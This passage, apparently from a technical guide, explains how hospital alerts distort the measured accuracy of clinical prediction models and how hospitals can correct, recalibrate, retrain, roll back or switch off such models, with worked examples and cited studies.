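Of 1,000 patients, 200 trigger alerts. If staff never saw the alerts and gave their usual care, 60 of the 200 would have the event, as would 40 of the other 800. But staff do see the alerts and prevent 24 of the 60 events. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) in the table is the share of patients without an alert who do not have the event.

| | If staff never saw the alerts | As the hospital records it |
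|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 with alerts | 60 | 36 |
| Events among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| PPV | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 47% |
| Specificity | 84% | 82% |
| NPV | 95% | 95% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns. An analyst who saw only the right-hand column after a good silent trial might conclude that the model had deteriorated and switch it off. Then 24 more patients in every 1,000 would have the event.

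The NPV does not change, because staff did nothing different for patients without alerts. The event rate among those patients is therefore worth tracking. If it rises from 5% to 7%, the model may be missing more cases or the event may have become more common, but successful treatment of flagged patients cannot explain the rise.

How far the other figures fall depends on whether treatment can prevent the event that the label records. Early treatment can prevent a cardiac arrest. If a patient already has sepsis, antibiotics may save their life, but the patient still had sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. Sepsis labels can even inflate measured accuracy. San Diego's label depends on a blood culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Alerts can also make staff look harder for a condition, which may be why recorded delirium rose at Mount Sinai Morningside after launch.

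### Recovering the true figures

Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that estimate how accurate the model would have looked if its alerts had changed nothing. Let *D* be the event, *A* an alert and *Ā* no alert, and let *E* be the change in the overall event rate that the alerts cause. Then

$$\text{PPV}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{E}{P(A)}\qquad\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\frac{P(D\mid \bar A)\,P(\bar A)}{P(D)-E}$$

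In the example, the alerts lower the event rate from 10% to 7.6%, so *E* is −0.024. The corrected PPV is 0.18 + 0.024/0.2, or 30%. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − (0.05 × 0.8)/(0.076 + 0.024), or 60%.

The hospital can observe every quantity in these formulas except *E*, because nobody sees what would have happened without the alerts. If nothing else had changed since launch, analysts could simply compare the event rates before and after. But patients and practice do change, so Ansari and colleagues estimate *E* from the treatment itself:

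$$E=e_{\text{after}}\,t_{\text{after}}-e_{\text{before}}\,t_{\text{before}}$$

Here *t* is the share of all patients who receive the treatment, and *e* is the average change it makes to the risk of those who receive it. Suppose staff treated 5% of patients before launch and 17% afterwards, and treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 20 percentage points. Then *E* is −0.20 × 0.17 + 0.20 × 0.05, which is −0.024 again.

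The correction depends on two main assumptions. The first is that staff respond only to alerts, so the model doesn't affect the care of patients below the threshold. This assumption fails if staff can see a ranked worklist or a score in the chart, or if the absence of an alert reassures a nurse. The second is that the hospital knows the effect of treatment. If analysts in the example put that effect at 10 points instead of 20, the corrected PPV would be 24%, and at 30 points it would be 36%. A hospital should therefore report a range. The error is smaller when alerts add few treatments. In a full intensive care unit, for example, alerts can change who gets a bed but not how many patients get one.

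If a new blood test or guideline changes treatment at the same time, Ansari and colleagues replace the event rate among patients without alerts with the rate from before launch. This removes the influence of the new test or guideline, but the old rate can't show whether the model has since begun to miss more cases.

The team measured the distortion in two simulations. In one, they took a published model of deterioration on general wards and altered the recorded outcomes as if staff had treated more of the flagged patients. When staff treated all of them and treatment always worked, the AUROC appeared to fall from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than chance, because most of the remaining events were in patients with low scores.

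The other simulation had a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than its true value and PPV about 65% lower, so a true PPV of 30% would appear to be about 10%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios tested.

The 40% and 65% figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the simulated treatment almost eliminated the risk in a typical patient, which few real treatments do. But the method will work less well in real hospitals than in the simulation. The simulated clinicians used only the recorded data, while real nurses and doctors also treat patients who look ill for reasons that never reach the record. Treated patients are then sicker than their data suggest, so treatment appears less effective than it is and the correction is too small. The formulas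 also cover only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so analysts would first have to reduce the hundreds of scores from a hospital stay to one.

### What a model learns from treated patients

A hospital that sees PPV fall may retrain the model on recent data. In the example, patients who triggered alerts now have an event rate of 18% instead of 30%, so a retrained model will give similar patients lower risks. Many will drop below the alert threshold, although they are as ill as before and the event rate fell only because staff treated the earlier patients. Recalibration does the same more crudely, by lowering predictions to match the outcomes of treated patients. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) and warned that refitting may not be the best response to an apparent decline in performance.

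*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency admission to hospital. The score is correctly higher for patients on a certain drug, so doctors take high-scoring patients off it, and fewer of them are admitted. Analysts then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions. Patients recorded as taking the drug did fairly well, so the new score underestimates its danger.

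Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth or settle on a misleading value. In an example adapted from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022), patients of a certain type have a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. The first model correctly predicts 50%. If staff treat everyone above a threshold of 20%, only 10% of these patients have the event, and the retrained model predicts 10%. These patients no longer trigger alerts, so staff stop treating them and their event rate returns to 50%. The next version predicts 50% again, and the cycle repeats.

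Now suppose that staff treat patients in proportion to the prediction, so they treat half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50%. Successive versions of the model predict 50%, 30%, 38% and 35%, and settle at about 36%. That prediction is accurate, since 36% of these patients do have the event once staff have reacted to it. But a clinician deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 50%. Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur even if each version fits its data perfectly. A model that fits better can also appear to do worse than the one it replaces, which may lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

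Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the loss of accuracy using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In their simulations, they varied how often staff followed a model's advice and how well the treatments worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. A fall in specificity from 80% to 60%, for example, would double the number of false alerts.

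Models also interfered with one another. A model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if it was trained after the hospital had begun using a model predicting kidney injury. When both ran together, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because the effect depends heavily on what staff do, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and they suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. Nurses in San Diego already create such a record when they answer an alert.

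### When a prediction brings about the outcome

Some predictions lead staff to withhold treatment, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of how predictions affect the outcomes they predict, gives the example of models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can persuade a clinical team to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care. If the patient then dies, the hospital records the prediction as correct.

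*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows how retraining can make this worse. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant get a prediction of 9%, so none of them receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. If ECMO machines have since improved and could now save some of these patients, the hospital's data won't show it.

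Ordinary monitoring can miss this kind of harm completely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited most.

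In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast tumours survive for six months. After the hospital stops treating fast tumours, only 30 of those patients survive, so 20 more people die. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because its predictions now separate survivors from non-survivors better.

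Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that such cases don't require extreme treatment effects, and they work out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. A typical hospital alert predicts a bad event, and staff treat the patients at high risk. If nobody received that treatment before launch, a falling AUROC means the alerts helped and a rising one means they did harm. The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no input and that the patient mix stays the same, so it doesn't establish whether a sepsis model on a changing ward helps or harms patients. It does show that a steady or falling AUROC isn't enough to judge a live model.

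They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has been useless for treatment decisions, at least for the event it predicts. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% still have the event 30% of the time, then either staff treated them as before or the extra treatment did not work. Sepsis is a partial exception, since an alert can save lives without preventing the sepsis it predicts. Even so, unchanged calibration after launch does not by itself show that the model is helping patients.

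Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes ahead of accuracy. Ansari and colleagues object that outcomes are a poor guide to the model's performance, because they also vary with the season, other changes in care and how far staff trust the alerts. Both points are sound. Outcomes show whether patients are better off, and accuracy helps to explain why if they are not. Analysts can use treatment rates to interpret a fall in PPV. If staff are treating more of the patients who trigger alerts, a plausible explanation is that treatment is preventing the predicted events. If treatment has not changed, analysts should suspect the model or its data.

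### Putting treatment into the model

Adding treatment to the model as another input usually fails to separate patients who were never at risk from those whom staff rescued, because clinicians treat the sickest patients. In past records, patients on antibiotics have more sepsis than patients without them, so the model gives patients on antibiotics a higher score. Treatment then lowers the patient's actual risk while raising the predicted risk. As Ansari and colleagues point out, the adjustment works only if the model includes everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and developers rarely build prediction models that way.

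A more careful version is *prediction under intervention*, which estimates a patient's risk under a stated treatment. The clinician might see a risk of 30% with usual care and 18% with immediate treatment, instead of one score. The meaning of each figure does not change when staff act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach in principle because it addresses the feedback and helps clinicians choose a treatment. Ideally, developers would train such a model on data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they must assume the records capture every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

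*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of causal method changes the estimated benefit of treatment. It used the records of 453,451 people in New Zealand whose family doctors had assessed their five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. For people with high blood pressure, the median risk was 4.9%. Depending on the method, lowering their blood pressure would reduce this to an estimated 3.2% to 4.5%, a benefit of between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points. Blood pressure treatment is one of the most thoroughly studied in medicine, so estimates for sepsis treatment, which staff adjust from hour to hour, are unlikely to be more certain.

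Most hospitals cannot change a vendor's model in this way, but they can apply the correction formulas to the model as it stands. Both methods need a credible estimate of the treatment's effect. The correction needs only the average effect among treated patients, whereas prediction under intervention needs an estimate for each patient, and any error in that estimate affects the prediction clinicians see. There are also CUSUM charts designed for this problem, but Ansari and colleagues report that one becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, and that another works only if the treatment was not in use before launch.

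### Withholding alerts at random

The surest way to learn what would happen without alerts is to withhold them for a random group of patients, called a *hold-out set*. The software still calculates and stores these patients' scores but doesn't show staff the scores or any alerts. Analysts can then measure accuracy in this group as they would in a silent trial, and can retrain the model on its data. The selection must be random. Patients who triggered an alert but went untreated can't be used instead, because a clinician may have judged that they did not need treatment.

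In the example, estimating a PPV of 30% to within 5 percentage points requires about 320 withheld alerts, which means a hold-out set of about 1,600 patients. The alerts prevent 24 events per 1,000 patients, so about 38 people in the hold-out set would have an event that an alert could have prevented. A hospital that held out a tenth of its patients would need 16,000 patients in all.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for the earlier question of whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Their method assigns predictions to people at random, regardless of their data, and checks whether the two groups have different outcomes. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

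$$N=3.84\times\frac{2(a+b)-(a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}$$

where *a* and *b* are the event rates in the two groups. For rates of 30% and 18%, *N* is about 97. At that size, however, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance takes about 200 people per group. If the rates were 30% and 28%, *N* would be nearly 4,000, so a small hospital might never detect the effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on simulated effects and on data from an online clothing shop. In a hospital, random predictions would mean telling nurses that some healthy patients were in danger and some sick ones were safe, which no ethics committee should allow. A hospital could instead randomise only whether staff see a genuine alert, but that is a small hold-out set, which gives a corrected PPV as well as a yes-or-no answer.

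The objection to any hold-out set is that doctors owe each patient the best available care, and a hospital that believes in its alerts would be withholding them from some patients for the sake of others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that the usual justification for randomising patients is missing, namely *equipoise*, or genuine uncertainty about which option is better. If a score has been shown to help, that uncertainty is gone, and if it does not help, the hospital has no reason to use it. Asking for consent does not solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model retrained on them may be wrong for everyone else.

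Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone out can be less ethical. A hold-out set limits the harm to the people in it, while a model that is out of date, or retrained on treated patients, gives everyone wrong risk estimates. Under their assumptions, if the population grows a thousandfold, the total harm grows a hundredfold with a hold-out set of the optimal size and a thousandfold with the alternatives. Chislett and colleagues also note that patients in the set lose only the score, since every treatment remains open to them and their doctors still use their own judgement. Randomising whole hospitals or regions would give neighbours the same care, but that care would depend on where a patient lives.

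Chislett and colleagues think the ethics of a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores are withheld from staff, depend on how quickly harm could follow. They consider a hold-out set arguable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that family doctors receive monthly and that predicts emergency admission within a year. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they call it a "gross violation" of research ethics, because the patients are already in hospital and a missed case can be fatal within hours. Unfortunately, withholding scores tends to be most dangerous for the models whose alerts change outcomes most.

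Chislett and colleagues assume in their verdict on sepsis that the alerts help patients. They accept that equipoise can exist when a hospital first turns a model on, because nobody there yet knows whether its alerts help. Launching the alerts on randomly chosen wards first would therefore be easier to defend than taking them away later. For a few months, the hospital could compare wards with and without alerts, measure the model's undistorted accuracy in live use, and estimate the *E* needed for the correction formulas once every ward has alerts.

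## When should a model be recalibrated, retrained or switched off?

A hospital that has confirmed a real decline in a model's performance can repair the data feed, recalibrate the model's output, retrain the model, replace it or switch it off. It should look for the cause first. Recalibration is the quickest way to change a model, but it only adjusts the predictions, and whatever made them wrong may still be present.

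### Finding the cause

Sometimes the model needs no change. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance suddenly dropped when new data-management software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers changed how the data entered the model, and it then worked with both the old and new software.

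A change in the outcome label can look like a change in patients. The supplement also reports that when Medicare introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among patients with sepsis fell. Recalibrating a model to the new labels would have raised everyone's predicted risk, although the patients were no sicker.

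Other declines come from how the hospital uses the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports on a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to assess a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136, because Vanderbilt had begun to run the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was only 22, so the model itself was not failing, and the hospital instead had to decide whether alerts were worthwhile in the new clinics.

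Vanderbilt also used a readmission model to judge its own quality of care. In the last year of monitoring, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall. If better care caused the fall, recalibrating the model would have hidden the improvement.

In their 2022 paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues recommend using a cause-and-effect diagram to organise the search for causes. The diagram shows the drop in performance at one end and groups possible causes on branches, such as changes in the outcome, the inputs, or the relation between them. They advise paying most attention to the inputs that most influence the score.

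The letter that the supplement accompanies, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), pairs common causes with remedies:

| Cause | Usual response |
|---|---|
| A software update changed how data reach the model | Repair the mapping, and retrain if that is not enough |
| A new device or laboratory test | Check the scores, then adjust or retrain if needed |
| The event has become rarer or more common | Recalibrate, and retrain if that is not enough |
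| A new treatment or standard of care | Retrain on data from after the change |
| A new definition of the condition | Probably retrain or redesign |
| A new disease or other sudden shock | Depends on the cause; perhaps switch off for a time |

Before retraining a model, analysts need to check whether treatment prompted by its alerts has changed patients' outcomes, because a model retrained on those outcomes can learn to rate dangerously ill patients as low risk.

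### The case against reflexive recalibration

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) defines reflexive recalibration as mathematically adjusting a miscalibrated model without considering why it is miscalibrated. In the paper's hypothetical example, Hospital A builds a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently, so Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B's methods are unusual, the recalibrated model will be wrong almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too, and the original would have been right.

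One prostate cancer model was developed from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history, including mild cancers in distant relatives. Doctors in ordinary practice tend to note family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in clinic data than it did in the trial. Recalibration can correct the average predicted risk, but the model will still give family history too little weight.

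Recalibrating a live model can hide a fault. Suppose lactate results stop arriving for a third of patients and the software treats the missing values as normal. Predicted risks fall, and the ratio of observed to expected events rises above 1. An analyst can raise every prediction until the ratio returns to 1, and the monitoring chart will then look normal. But patients whose dangerous lactate results are missing will still score too low, and everyone else will score too high.

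Swaminathan and colleagues also object to requiring every hospital to recalibrate to its "local needs". About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and a separate validation study at each would cost too much. This argument is weaker for a hospital that already monitors a live model, since it is collecting the outcome labels anyway. Some evidence also suggests that unneeded recalibration does little harm. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that recalibration generally did not worsen the measures it evaluated, even in a region where the model may not have needed it. However, those measures would not detect a broken lactate feed.

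Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration once somebody has looked for the cause, and they accept that a partial explanation may have to be enough. A hospital can reasonably limit the search to a week or two and then recalibrate, provided it records that the cause is unknown and keeps checking.

### From a small adjustment to a new model

The smallest update is *intercept-only recalibration*. If $p$ is the original prediction and $p'$ the new one, then

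$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Analysts estimate the single number $a$ by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes while holding the original log-odds fixed. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, used this method where the researchers suspected the event had become more or less common.

*Logistic recalibration* adds a slope, $b$:

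$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A slope below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate, which suits an overfitted model. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.8$, a risk of 90% becomes 85% and a risk of 2% becomes 4%.

Flexible recalibration does not assume a straight line. The best-known version, *isotonic regression*, sorts patients by predicted risk and fits a staircase that never goes down. Each step is the observed event rate among the patients on it. This can correct errors of almost any shape, but the steps may reflect chance. If a step covers 20 patients, one extra event raises their predicted risk by 5 percentage points. Everyone on a step also gets the same new risk, so the model can no longer rank them. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues warn of both problems with flexible methods in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*.

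None of these methods can help if particular inputs have become more or less predictive of the outcome. Retraining re-estimates the weight of every input. A new model may also use different inputs, a different outcome label or a different type of algorithm.

| Update | What it changes | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | Everyone's odds, by the same factor | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | Also how extreme the predictions are | 2 |
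| Isotonic regression | The whole curve from old risk to new | One per step |
| Retraining | The weight of every input | 15 for a regression with 14 inputs |
| New model | Inputs, label or algorithm | Often thousands |

The more numbers analysts estimate from the same patients, the more the result reflects chance. Michigan's model for *Clostridioides difficile* infection has 8,070 inputs, and the hospital recorded 188 infections in the year the model ran live. That is plenty for recalibrating the model with an intercept and a slope, but retraining 8,070 weights on those infections alone would mostly fit noise. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, retraining on recent patients also discards what the old model learned and may do no better than recalibration.

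### How recalibration changes the alerts

Suppose a model predicted an average risk of 10% for 1,667 recent patients, but only 100 of them, or 6%, had the event. The log-odds of 10% is −2.20 and the log-odds of 6% is −2.75, so the intercept needs to fall by about 0.55. The fitted shift will be slightly larger if risks vary widely, for example 0.59 if half the patients had a predicted risk of 2% and the other half 18%.

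Lowering the log-odds by 0.55 multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.57:

| Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 36.5% |

Every patient's predicted risk falls, but their ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. Logistic recalibration also preserves the ranking as long as the slope is positive.

The alerts do change. If the alert threshold is 20%, a patient with an old risk of 30% triggered an alert before recalibration but no longer does. Keeping the threshold at 20% has the same effect as raising it to about 30% on the old scale. To keep the same alerts, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 12.6%.

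Whether a hospital should keep its alert threshold after recalibration depends on how it chose the threshold. A hospital that chose 20% because it considers patients at that risk worth assessing should keep it. The patients who no longer trigger alerts had true risks of about 13% to 20%, so by the hospital's own standard they should never have triggered them. A hospital that set its threshold to catch 80% of cases, as San Diego did, must recalculate it from the recalibrated scores.

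Recalibrating a model without changing its alert threshold can make it miss many more patients, as Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*. The model runs daily at Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and refers high-risk patients to dietitians. It overestimated risk, especially in women. Logistic recalibration on 49,652 patients cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 19 percentage points to 1 in later patients. But sensitivity fell from 75% to 35%, while PPV rose from 47% to 60%. In women, sensitivity after recalibration was 27%. Liou and colleagues expect a lower threshold to restore sensitivity. It should, because the model still ranks patients in the same order, but it would also bring back most of the old false alerts.

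The size of the correction is uncertain. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept extends at least 0.2 on either side of the estimate, so the patient with an old risk of 30% has a corrected risk between about 17% and 23%. With only 20 events, the range is 14% to 28%, which is too wide to tell whether that patient belongs above a 20% threshold.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

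In 2017, Vergouwe and colleagues published a closed testing procedure for choosing whether to leave a model unchanged, update its intercept, update its intercept and slope, or refit all its weights. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out the steps and extends them to models with more than two outcomes.

The procedure uses likelihood ratio tests. The log-likelihood measures how well a model's predictions fit the observed outcomes, and values closer to zero are better. Refitting always gives the best fit to the patients used for it, so each test checks whether a simpler version fits significantly worse. The test statistic is

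$$2\times(\text{log-likelihood of refitted model}-\text{log-likelihood of simpler version})$$

Analysts compare the test statistic with a critical value that depends on how many more parameters are estimated in the refitted model. Suppose the model in the example has 14 inputs, and the log-likelihoods are −345 for the original model, −330 with a new intercept, −329.5 with a new intercept and slope, and −321 after refitting.

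| Comparison with refitting | Extra numbers | Statistic | Critical value at 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 | 48 | 25.0 | Significantly worse, so continue |
| New intercept | 14 | 18 | 23.7 | Not significantly worse, so stop |

The analysts change only the intercept. If the original model had passed the first test, they would have left it alone. If the second test had been significant, they would have tested a version with a new intercept and slope in the same way, and refitted the model only if that version also fitted significantly worse. Testing in this order keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update close to 5%.

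The procedure finds statistical differences that may not matter to patients. With data from ten times as many patients, small differences in the weights could become statistically significant and lead to a refit that changes hardly any alerts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* adds that such tests do not check whether the chosen update makes the model good enough to use. Likelihood ratio tests of this kind also suit regressions better than large neural networks, but the same Vanderbilt group has published a nonparametric alternative that works with other types of model.

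### On a schedule, after an alarm or continuously

Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports that updating models on a fixed schedule, though easy to plan, is inefficient and sometimes makes them worse. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared schedules that allowed between 3 and 24 updates over the same period. Strategies that always recalibrated or refitted the model made every scheduled update. Closed testing at the same intervals sometimes kept the current model, so it made fewer updates in every comparison. A hospital can therefore review a model on a schedule without changing it each time.

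The alternative is to update when a drift detector raises an alarm. At the Veterans Affairs hospitals, Davis and colleagues' three models needed 12 recalibrations this way, compared with 60 on a six-monthly schedule. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, the software checked models for COVID-19 patients after every 500 new patients and updated them when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. For the study's main 28-day model, every updating method reduced that gap by about 10 points compared with leaving the model alone, with similar AUROCs. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as full logistic recalibration in this crisis, when the death rate changed quickly.

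Continuous updating adjusts the model after every outcome or small batch of outcomes. It can respond sooner than an alarm and may improve a model that has not declined. Feng and colleagues describe two risks of continual retraining. A model retrained only on the latest patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones (*catastrophic forgetting*), while a model retrained on all past patients may adapt too slowly.

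#### Updating with a guarantee

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that limits these dangers by leaving the original model in place and continuously updating a small logistic regression on top of it. The method starts with a *prior*, a range of plausible values for the regression's intercept and slope, centred on their initial estimates. Each new outcome shifts and narrows this range according to Bayes' theorem, and the prediction is an average over the values that remain plausible. The narrower the prior, the more slowly the model changes. A second version, called MarBLR, also assumes that the true intercept and slope can change over time.

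The guarantee concerns the average *log loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. A patient given a 20% risk adds 0.22 if they stay well and 1.61 if they have the event. *Type I regret* is how much worse the updated model does than the original on this measure, and *Type II regret* is how much worse it does than the best series of updates that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. For the simpler version, the limit on Type I regret shrinks roughly in proportion to

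$$\frac{d}{T}\ln\left(1+\frac{T}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values being updated and $T$ is the number of patients. With two values, this expression is 0.022 after 500 patients and 0.003 after 5,000. With 12 values, it is still 0.090 after 500, so the guarantee is most useful for small updates. It holds however the data change, even if the change is as unfavourable as possible.

The team tested the method on 108,002 admissions to the University of California, San Francisco, from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnoses became less common over the period. On an index of calibration error where 0 is perfect, the unchanged model averaged 1.53, the simple Bayesian update 0.69 and MarBLR 0.45. The AUROC was almost the same for all three, at 0.904, 0.906 and 0.907 respectively. Combining the original model with one that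 the software repeatedly retrained raised the AUROC to about 0.925. The retrained model alone ranked patients equally well but was less well calibrated. The original was trained on only 2,500 admissions, and retraining with up to 40 times as much data added only about 0.02 to the AUROC.

The guarantee covers the average patient over the whole period. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues point out that an updated model can do worse than the original for a while, especially early on when there are few outcomes, or throughout the period for one group of patients. In a simulation, letting the update differ between two groups improved calibration in the smaller group and made it slightly worse in the larger one. The method also needs unbiased outcome labels, so a hospital whose alerts prevent the predicted event cannot rely on it without correcting for treatment.

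#### The kidney-injury study

The neural networks in Xu, Liu and colleagues' *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model* (2025) needed more than recalibration because they had lost the ability to rank patients by risk. The networks predicted acute kidney injury within 24 hours, using data from 150,373 admissions to a hospital in Sichuan, China. To fix the problem, the team tried a redesigned network that better followed short-term changes in test results, and refitting every six months on all the data so far.

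They first trained six models on data from 2019 and left them unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for three of them.

| Model | 2019 | Early 2020 | Late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned network | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.776 |
| Standard recurrent network | 0.945 | 0.758 | 0.761 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.828 |

By late 2021, logistic regression ranked patients better than any of the neural networks. Xu and colleagues report that refitting slowed the decline and that the redesigned network with regular refitting did best. But not all of the decline looks like gradual drift, because the standard recurrent network lost nearly all its advantage in the first half-year and then stayed level. This suggests that it had overfitted the 2019 data or that the pandemic changed the patients abruptly. Xu and colleagues did not compare refitting intervals, so their results cannot show that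 six months is the right one.

A hospital that chooses a complex model should budget for retraining it. For a simpler model whose ranking of patients by risk is stable, the evidence favours regular reviews, an alarm for calibration drift, and the smallest update that passes a test. Continuous updating is easiest to justify for the intercept and slope, because hospitals can limit the damage from a bad update to them.

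### Releasing an update

An update can make a model worse, so the hospital should repeat many of its pre-launch checks. Analysts should fit the update on one period and test it on a later one, because any update looks good on the patients used to fit it. They should compare the old and new versions on the same patients, at the thresholds staff will use, and review the cases where only one version would trigger an alert. In the worked example, these are the patients with a predicted risk between 20% and 30% under the old version. If several of them later had the event, the hospital may decide to lower the threshold.

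The new version then runs silently beside the live one. If only the intercept has changed, this is mainly to check that the software applies it correctly, which takes days. A retrained model can fail in new ways, so it must run silently until there are enough events to measure its accuracy, as in a first silent trial.

For each version of the model, the hospital should keep the weights or code, the dates of the training data, the outcome label, the threshold, the test results, the reason for the change and the name of whoever approved it. Every stored score needs its version number, or a control chart will mix scores from two models without anyone knowing. The charts need a new baseline after each version change.

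Staff need to know about the change beforehand. Otherwise, a nurse who sees a patient's risk drop from 30% to 20% overnight could easily conclude the patient is improving. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* gives the example of the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which shows a banner about recent updates and asks for feedback. A major revision, or the return of a model after a pause, needs a fuller explanation.

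To prepare for a *rollback*, the hospital keeps the previous version ready to run, ideally still scoring patients silently, and decides in advance what would make it switch back, such as the number of alerts being more than 50% above the forecast for two days. Rolling back helps only if the update caused the problem. If a laboratory feed failed on the same day, the old version will be wrong too.

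Hospitals have fewer options with a vendor's model, since the licence may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and regulators have their own rules on changes. But if staff see only alerts, the hospital can usually get the same effect as recalibration by moving the alert threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% on the vendor's scale selects almost exactly the same patients as recalibrating the model and keeping the threshold at 20%.

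### When to switch a model off

The clearest reason to stop the alerts is a fault that makes the scores meaningless and can't be repaired within hours. A hospital should also stop them if they do more harm than good by its own weighting of true and false alerts. If it considers one true alert worth nine false ones, the net benefit turns negative when PPV falls below 10%. Mishra and colleagues point out that a miscalibrated model can do harm even before then, because a recalibrated version might help patients much more. That is a reason to update the model promptly and to switch it off only if no available update makes it good enough.

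A model that stays accurate can also become unsuitable if staff can't keep up with its alerts or if the response the alerts prompt no longer suits the patients. Both concerns arose at the University of Michigan in April 2020. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, it paused the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for clinical AI, later said the number had "felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

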